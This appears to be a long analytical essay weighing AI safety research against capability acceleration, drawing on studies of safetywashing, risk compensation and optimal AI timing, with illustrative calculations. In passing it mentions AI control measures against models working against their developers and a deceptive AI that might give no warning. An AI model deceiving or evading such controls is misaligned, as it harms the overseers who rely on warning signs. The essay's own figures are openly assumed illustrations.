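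Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Companies may do this for public relations, and researchers may do it to win grants. People may also assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research.

A high correlation suggests that larger models tend to improve on that benchmark without special effort, so others would make much of the same progress without the safety work aimed at it. It doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable. The negative correlations suggest that some problems get worse as models improve. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that scaling won't solve.

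Their models are now old, but later studies found similarly mixed results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same kind. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which suggests that some safety training makes models less useful.

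Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, including one that asks models to judge whether recorded actions are unsafe. The models' overall accuracy on this test had a correlation of 0.71 with their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their ability to recognise harmless actions had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, but that correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models. This is a reason not to rely too much on any correlation from a couple of dozen models, including the correlations in *Safetywashing*.

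*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have.

### When safety makes people bolder

Drivers with safer cars may drive faster. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) applies this idea to AI. It cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that American drivers had offset most of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Trammell points out that this kind of offset could cancel part of the benefit, all of it, or more than all of it.

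Safety work could backfire if it leads a company to release a system it would otherwise hold back. Suppose a company will release a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. At 12%, it holds the system back, so the system causes no catastrophe. Safety researchers then lower the risk to 9%, the company releases the system, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 9%. A case in Trammell's model works similarly. The release could still be worthwhile if the benefits were large enough. And if a rival would have released a similar system anyway, holding this one back would not have reduced the risk to zero.

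One reply to Trammell is that compensation requires "meaningful restraint". A company that is already going as fast as it can won't speed up when its systems become safer. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed releases over safety problems. Research that solved these problems would end the delays, so some safety research now speeds up releases. This need not be bad, since the released models would be safer.

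In Gan's model, faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit of better safety research, which suggests that the loss can be substantial without being total.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, go further and argue that safety work may do harm even if it succeeds in preventing accidents. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling eventually, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now. Their argument about AI has four premises:

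1. AI is certain to fail at some point, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

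The first premise doesn't follow from the fact that some danger will always remain. If the hazard is 0.1 in the first year and halves every year after, it adds up to 0.2 over all time, and the chance that AI ever fails is about 18%. Failure is certain only if the hazard's total over all time is infinite.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think safety is unlikely to improve fast enough. Safety depends on fallible people and institutions, it gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and even a brief lapse could be disastrous when AI is very powerful. These are good reasons to doubt that the hazard will fall quickly, but not to be certain of failure. They concede that a superintelligent AI might simply ignore us.

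The argument has some force even without certainty. Suppose an early failure would do one unit of damage and end AI development, while a later failure would do ten units. A safety measure that is certain to prevent the early failure is then worthwhile only if it also has more than a 90% chance of preventing the later one.

The second premise is plausible on average, but mitigation could make it false. Antiviral drugs could limit the harm from a virus that an AI designed, just as a net makes a climber's high fall less harmful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that undoing damage is often harder than causing it, and that mitigation may also delay failures until AI is more powerful. They accept that some measures do enough to prevent failures and limit their harm to be worthwhile, like handles on the rock face that help the climber hold on and also slow her fall.

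The third premise fails for safety measures that hold AI back, such as a pause. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that the paper overlooks the central proposal of people like Yudkowsky, which is to stop AI progress. Another commenter said that developers were rushing ahead even without any promising safety methods. If so, withholding safety methods would not hold AI back for long.

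The argument is also weak where it moves from the first failure to the whole outcome. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes his first attack larger, but we should obviously save it if he will attack the town and the city anyway. They answer that we can't be sure the later disasters will happen, and that an early disaster might make later ones less likely.

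The argument therefore depends on whether an early failure would stop AI development. In the example above, suppose developers would carry on after the early failure, leaving an 80% chance of the later one. Without the safety measure, the expected damage is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. The measure is then worthwhile if its chance of preventing the later failure is above 10%, rather than above 90%.

The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that developers would carry on, since OpenAI soon resumed the training it had paused that summer. But the attack killed nobody, and it helped persuade Amodei that AI companies should slow down. A disaster that killed 10,000 people might have a much larger effect.

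### Should anyone hope for warning signs?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider using accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. On this view, preventing accidents may increase the risk by keeping the public complacent. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* compares safety work to a thermostat. Warning signs make people do more of it, which reduces the warning signs, and people then do less. The paper favors holding back AI control, meaning measures to contain a model that might be working against its developers, until AI could take over the world if these measures weren't in place.

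But perhaps nobody will know when that time has come. A company that put off these measures would also have less practice with them when it needed them. The post expresses similar uncertainty. Its main, less drastic recommendation is that donors fund political advocacy and ways to verify treaties, which don't make warning signs less likely.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt it would work. People who profit from AI could call a small accident a fixable glitch, a very large one could come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning. They suggest instead using anger about lost jobs to win a ban, even if this means speeding up automation for a while. This plan has some of the same problems because, as they acknowledge, mass unemployment could bring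 authoritarian governments to power and make international cooperation harder.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) rejects an earlier step in *AI Survival Stories*, arguing that the paper does not show that very powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. If that conflict might not happen, the case for letting accidents happen is much weaker, because they would cause certain harm to prevent an uncertain disaster.

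### Changing the order of arrival

People who cannot stop a technology may still be able to choose what comes before it. Nick Bostrom called this *differential technological development* in a 2002 paper on existential risks. In *Superintelligence*, he recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from nature or other technologies. Even if every possible technology will eventually be built, the order can determine how long people face a danger without protection.

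Suppose dangerous AI arrives in 2030, a reliable way to detect its deception arrives in 2032, and the hazard rate for catastrophe between the two is 0.1 a year. The probability of catastrophe in those two years is 18%. If researchers finish the detector a year earlier, the probability falls to 9.5%, although both technologies still arrive. If their work also brings dangerous AI forward by three months, the gap between the two arrivals is 15 months and the probability is about 12%. The work would have to bring dangerous AI forward by a full year to cancel the whole gain.

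In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and funders. They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend people against it, or replace it with something less risky. In AI, these might be a better way to control a model, software that repairs security holes before an attacker finds them, and a system that can do useful scientific work without acting on its own. Funders have to predict which technologies will reduce risk and be able to change when those technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

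Bostrom also saw that some technologies are hard to develop separately. He discussed whole brain emulation, or copying a human brain in a computer, as a possible route to superintelligence. Neuroscientists working towards it might first learn enough to build brain-inspired AI, which could be more dangerous than emulation. Ren and colleagues' term "differential safety progress" reflects the same concern, since it covers only research that improves safety more than other abilities.

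None of this requires much freedom over the order of inventions, since the detector in the example moves by only one year.

### When is a project with both effects worth doing?

A project that makes AI safer but also speeds it up lowers the risk on balance if

R > a × r

where R is the risk it removes directly, a is the number of months by which it brings AI forward, and r is the risk that each lost month adds. In the running example, r is about 0.46 percentage points at the start if people would have used the time well.

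Suppose a new training method removes 3% of the hazard behind the assumed 20% chance of catastrophe. This alone lowers the chance by about 0.54 percentage points. If the method also makes models easier to sell and brings AI forward by two weeks, the lost time adds back about 0.21 points, for a net reduction of about a third of a point. The two effects cancel if the method brings AI forward by about five weeks. If it brings AI forward by two months, it raises the risk overall by about 0.4 points.

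Both sides of the rule should count only what others would not have done. Suppose companies would have supplied 80% of the two-month acceleration anyway, because the method is profitable, but only 30% of its safety benefit. The researchers then lower the risk by about 0.38 points directly and raise it by about 0.18 points by speeding AI up, so their work reduces the risk after all. If companies would instead have supplied most of the safety benefit and little of the acceleration, this correction would make the net effect on risk worse.

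The value of r is the most uncertain part. If researchers would have learned nothing in the lost months, r is slightly negative and spillover does no harm. But anyone who thinks safety research achieves so little should also doubt that R is large.

An ordinary safety project probably speeds AI up only a little. On the assumed figures, eleven more safety researchers lower the risk by about 0.036 points. A speedup of about two and a half days would cancel that benefit. If a tenth of their work helps capabilities, 5,000 people work on capabilities, and a 1% increase in effort speeds progress by 0.5% over four years, the eleven researchers would bring AI forward by about four hours.

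Someone working on a technique like RLHF could still speed AI up by more than this average, though. Christiano guesses that his work alone may have brought powerful AI a few days closer.

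## Is effort worth more spent on safety or on acceleration?

If advanced AI would cure diseases and end poverty, bringing it forward by a few days would have benefits as well as dangers. About 170,000 people die every day, so a system that could prevent all those deaths would save about 1.2 million people by arriving a week sooner.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses this figure to make perhaps the strongest case for speed. Bostrom objects to comparing building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because not building it is also unsafe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will die without one. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but can also wait too long.

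In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Successful AI would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching AI has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose and the most to gain from early AI, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

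In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that he has left the question of future generations for later work.

The 97% limit comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. For anyone who thinks AI will arrive eventually, the useful comparison is between AI now and AI somewhat later.

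### What a year's delay costs people now alive

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of living people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent all these deaths unless it caused a catastrophe, and assume again a 20% chance of catastrophe. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of an expected 0.75% × 0.8, or 0.6%, of people now alive. A rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance that everyone dies would cause as many expected deaths, so counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.6 points.

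In the running example, a year in which safety research goes well lowers the assumed probability from 20% to 15.6%, about seven times the reduction needed. On average, about 300 million more of the people now alive would survive. If research achieves nothing, the probability rises to 21.6%, and the year's deaths bring the total loss to about 2.2 percentage points. To break even, research has to remove about 12% of the remaining hazard during the year, or 9% if the year's deaths are not counted.

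A second year of successful research lowers the probability by 2.5 points, a third by 1.1 and a fourth by only 0.2, while the loss from each year of delay stays at 0.6 or 0.7 points. On these assumed figures, a three-year delay is best for people now alive.

The calculation treats every death as equally bad. This makes sense if AI would have restored an 85-year-old to youth and let her live as many more centuries as a child would. If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, the loss from a year's delay would be about 0.15 points.

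### How long Bostrom's model would wait

Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, g, every year. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is −ln(1 − g), and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model says to launch at once. Starting from a 20% risk, it gives these waits:

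| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Bostrom's result | With future years discounted by 3% a year | With today's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 11.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The last column is not Bostrom's. He sets m₀ at 2.5% because a constant death rate of one in 40 gives people an average of 40 years to live. The actual rate is only about 0.75%, and it will rise as the people now alive grow older. His model therefore overstates the harm from the first years of delay. The 11.4 years in the last column is too long because it assumes that the death rate never rises.

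Launching early can make sense when safety research is slow, because waiting gains little, or when it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

Discounting future years can lengthen the wait, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that AI might add to a life but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. But if life after AI would also be much better than life today, an impatient person wants to reach it quickly. With the same 3% discount rate and life after AI twice as good, the wait at 10% safety progress falls from 2.6 years to zero.

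Bostrom ultimately recommends reaching the capability quickly, then pausing before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects a burst of safety progress once the system exists, because researchers could study it directly and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, AI would take five years to arrive, and safety would improve by 5% a year until then. After that, safety would improve at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% for the next year. If the initial risk is 20% and a planner can control the whole schedule, the best plan is to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years once AI arrives.

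Such a plan requires a developer that can hold a finished system for more than a year without losing control of it or being overtaken, but the leading developers are only a few months apart. If they rushed the first stage and then couldn't pause, they would have given up five years of safety research for nothing.

### Higher incomes and longer lives

AI might also make people much richer. Jones asks how much danger this would justify in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2024. In his first model, using AI raises everyone's consumption by g a year but carries a yearly probability δ of human extinction. People should continue as long as

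δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, v is about 6, because people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the cost of continuing is 6% and the gain is 10%. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and people should stop at once.

As people grow richer, v rises, so even in the 1% case they eventually stop. When they stop depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance.

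The same model shows why a poor person might want faster AI. American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. With γ at 1, the formula implies that someone who consumes a fiftieth as much as the average American would accept a yearly risk of up to 4.8% for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the American. This assumes the growth reaches the poor person, which would depend on who owned the AI and how governments taxed it.

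Jones's second model has a single risk, which people face when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If catastrophe means extinction and γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would not justify the 20% risk in the running example, but halving the death rate would. Extra wealth can benefit a person only so much, while a longer life directly offsets the risk of dying. The case for acceleration is therefore much stronger if AI brings medical advances than if it only brings wealth.

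Jones's table compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so it doesn't show that anyone should hurry. He points out that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model, and his corrected calculations favour a pause in some cases.

### If future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people. On these figures, every second that humanity delays settling them would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

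Bostrom concludes that safety should take priority over speed, even though this argument seems to strongly favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years would waste only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk of such a permanent loss by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with the threshold of 0.6 points for people now alive.

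The conclusion assumes that future lives will be worth living, that they count as much as present ones, and that creating additional people is good. It also depends on the kind of catastrophe. A disaster that killed a billion people would be terrible on any view, but the survivors might rebuild, and then most of the long future would remain.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would reach a different answer. If those people have no chance of living long enough to share in the distant future, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which makes it one great tragedy among others. If some of them might live that long, they need safety, but they also need new medicine before they die. Bostrom works out this second case in his 2026 paper.

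For anyone who cares about the long-term future, the main risk of a pause is that it never ends. Bostrom warns in a 2026 paper that governments might keep extending a temporary ban. In the running example, a year of successful research raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 84.4%. If the pause had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent ban lost as much of the future as extinction would, that benefit would almost disappear.

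Future generations would also benefit from getting AI sooner if it would end other dangers to humanity. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the best time to deploy AI is when the yearly reduction in its risk has fallen to the yearly risk from everything else. If that outside risk is 0.1% a year, deployment should wait until another year of safety work would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points. The model also suggests that a selfish actor who wants to survive should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity.

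### Does faster progress add good years?

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord (2024) asks more broadly what would happen if science, technology, institutions and values all moved ahead by one year. Progress has generally improved people's lives, so it seems this would make every later year better.

Ord points out that the value of speeding up progress by a year depends on how humanity ends. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example because the Sun burns out, people skip a year at today's standard of living and gain one at the much higher standard of the final years. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through a weapon that someone eventually invents, the end also comes a year sooner. People then lose a year at today's standard and gain nothing.

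He does not claim that advancing progress is bad. If the final years were ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that the end date was fixed would be enough to offset the one year lost, because the expected gain would be 10% × 10, or the value of one present year.

Suppose the 20% chance of catastrophe in the running example comes from a dangerous step in AI development, and that humanity otherwise survives until a fixed end. Moving everything forward by a year loses one present year and has an 80% chance of adding a final one, so it is worthwhile if final years are at least 1.25 times as good as present ones. But it adds at most one good year to a future that might last millions of years, so even a very small rise in the probability of catastrophe would cancel the gain.

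Ord considers speeding up progress in general. Accelerating AI is less balanced, since institutions and safety methods may not keep up. Ord thinks that if general progress turns out to bring humanity's end closer, people should advance only certain kinds of progress, perhaps including moral and institutional progress.

### One person-year of each

A researcher choosing a job can't delay or advance AI by a year. To estimate one person's effect, suppose that 10,000 people work on capabilities and that 1% more input speeds progress by 0.5%. One extra researcher working for a year would increase the input by 0.01% and speed up that year's progress by 0.005%, so AI would arrive about 26 minutes sooner.

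For people now alive, getting AI a year sooner is worth as much as lowering the risk by 0.6 percentage points, so getting it 26 minutes sooner is worth 0.00003 points. That is equivalent to saving about 2,500 lives, far more than almost anyone saves in a year of work. The figure is this large because it assumes that AI would prevent every death, and someone who believes that might feel obligated to accelerate AI.

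Suppose the safety work done before AI arrives totals 1,000 person-years, about as much as the field now does in a year. Suppose also that b, the exponent that measures how much safety work reduces the hazard, is 0.2. One extra person-year of safety work then lowers the assumed 20% risk by about 0.0036 points. That is equivalent to about 290,000 lives, or roughly 120 times the value of the person-year of acceleration.

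A factor of ten comes from the size of the two fields, since one person is a larger share of 1,000 people working on safety than of 10,000 working on capabilities. The remaining factor of twelve comes from assuming that 1% more safety work lowers the risk by 0.036 points, while 1% more capabilities work for a year brings benefits worth 0.003 points.

The advantage of safety work is smaller if AI is further away. If the same 1,000 safety researchers work for four years before it arrives, they do 4,000 person-years of work, and one more person-year adds only a quarter as much. Safety work is then about 30 times as valuable as acceleration.

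This comparison favors acceleration because it assumes that AI is no more dangerous when it arrives sooner. In the running example, a month of well-used time at the start reduces risk by about 0.46 points, so losing 26 minutes of it would add about 0.00028 points, nine times the benefit of saving lives sooner. On these assumed figures, the extra capabilities researcher does more harm than good unless safety researchers would have wasted the time.

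If future generations count equally, saving people from ordinary causes of death hardly affects the total. Acceleration then helps mainly by ending other threats to humanity's survival. If those threats carry a risk of 0.1% a year, a person-year of acceleration is worth about 0.000004 points, and a person-year of safety work is worth about 900 times as much.

### What would reverse the ranking?

The table shows how much each input alone would have to change for the two person-years to be equally valuable to people now alive. The other inputs stay at their assumed values, and earlier AI is assumed to be no more dangerous than later AI.

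| Input | Value in the example | Equal value if safety work totals 1,000 person-years | Equal value if it totals 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.2 | 0.0017 | 0.007 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 20% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Yearly chance of another disaster that AI would prevent | None | 59% | 19% |

If b were 0.0017, doubling all safety work would lower the 20% risk by only about 0.02 percentage points. Some pessimists may believe current safety research is nearly useless in this way. But those who believe it because the problem is too hard usually also think the risk is far above 20%, and they have little reason to want AI sooner.

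A low probability of catastrophe is a more natural reason to favour acceleration. Someone who puts the probability at one in a thousand would value a person-year of acceleration about twice as much as a person-year of safety work in the first case, and about seven times as much in the second. Much of the disagreement between supporters of speed and safety may therefore be about the size of the risk rather than ethics.

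Other dangers would have to be extreme to reverse the ranking on their own, although they could make a long delay a mistake. If AI would prevent a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the loss from a year's delay rises by about 0.8 points, to about 1.4 points. A successful year of safety research would still gain more than that, but a mediocre one might not.

If losing time does as much harm as in the running example, capability spillover would cancel the benefit of a year of safety research only if it brought AI forward by more than six hours, about 15 times as much as the average capabilities researcher does in a year. That would be a reason to choose a different safety project rather than to work on acceleration, because earlier AI would be harmful in this case.

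The ranking would also change if enough people moved into safety work. With b at 0.2, safety work would have to grow from 1,000 to about 54,000 person-years before another person-year of it was worth no more than a person-year of acceleration. A society could therefore put most of its effort into capabilities and still gain more from adding a safety researcher than from adding a capabilities researcher.

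### When the benefits arrive

AI's cures will take time to reach everyone, because new drugs need clinical trials, factories have to make them, and hospitals have to reach people who live far away. If every cure still comes a fixed number of years after AI, delaying AI by a year delays every cure by a year. The people who die because of the delay are those who would have been saved in the first year of the cures, and there are about as many of them as there would be if the cures arrived at the same time as AI.

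A one-year delay does less harm if doctors and governments can use the time to prepare, for example by setting up faster trials. It also does less harm if ordinary medicine or specialised AI would find some of the cures anyway, since the delay postpones only the benefits that require the dangerous system. Bostrom agrees that an anti-aging treatment developed without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because trials and worldwide distribution take time.

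A small discount rate can make someone who cares about the whole future almost as impatient as someone who cares only about people now alive. Without discounting, a year's delay breaks even for the first person if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost nothing. If people value benefits 1% less for each year they have to wait, the delay has to lower that probability by about 0.8 percentage points, given the assumed 20% risk. At a 3% discount rate, it has to lower the probability by about 2.4 points.

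There are good reasons to discount some future benefits, such as the chance that something else will prevent them. But Ord objects to discounting a person's welfare just because that person lives later. He argues that if faster progress brings humanity's end closer, discounting can make faster progress look good only by neglecting the people who would have lived at the end.

A lower discount rate doesn't always favour caution, though. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ at 2, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on death rates. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and a lower discount rate gives them more weight. The model assumes that people would never get these longer lives without AI, so its results have little bearing on a delay of a few years.

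### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

Many of these numbers are guesses, and changing them can completely change some of the answers. Jones calls his 1% and 2% yearly risks "completely made up", yet with γ at 1, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI-driven growth to none. A critic in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that readers would remember the surgery metaphor and a vague sense that acceleration is good, but forget the moral and practical problems that the model leaves out. The reply was that caring about existing people may be one part of a more plausible moral view, so its implications are worth working out.

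A government that lets companies proceed, a donor who funds safety research and an engineer who accepts a capabilities job all act as if some values were more likely than others, even if they refuse to estimate them. Writing the values down lets other people dispute them. Ord recommends models because they can show what would have to be true for advancing progress to be good.

Some conclusions also hold even if the numbers behind them change considerably. Suppose safety research has only a 10% chance of working as well as the example assumes, and otherwise achieves nothing. A person-year of safety work is still worth about 12 times as much as one of acceleration if safety work totals 1,000 person-years, and about three times as much if it totals 4,000. A more serious doubt is whether safety research reduces risk on balance. If it were as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same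 amount, its expected value would be zero, however large its possible effect.

The break-even for a year's delay is closer, and evidence gathered along the way could change the answer. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers test an AI system each time safety work has cut its risk by a fifth, and the chance that the system fails a test equals its remaining risk. With five years of preparation, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where the system already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in both scenarios, but only because developers in the model act on the results.
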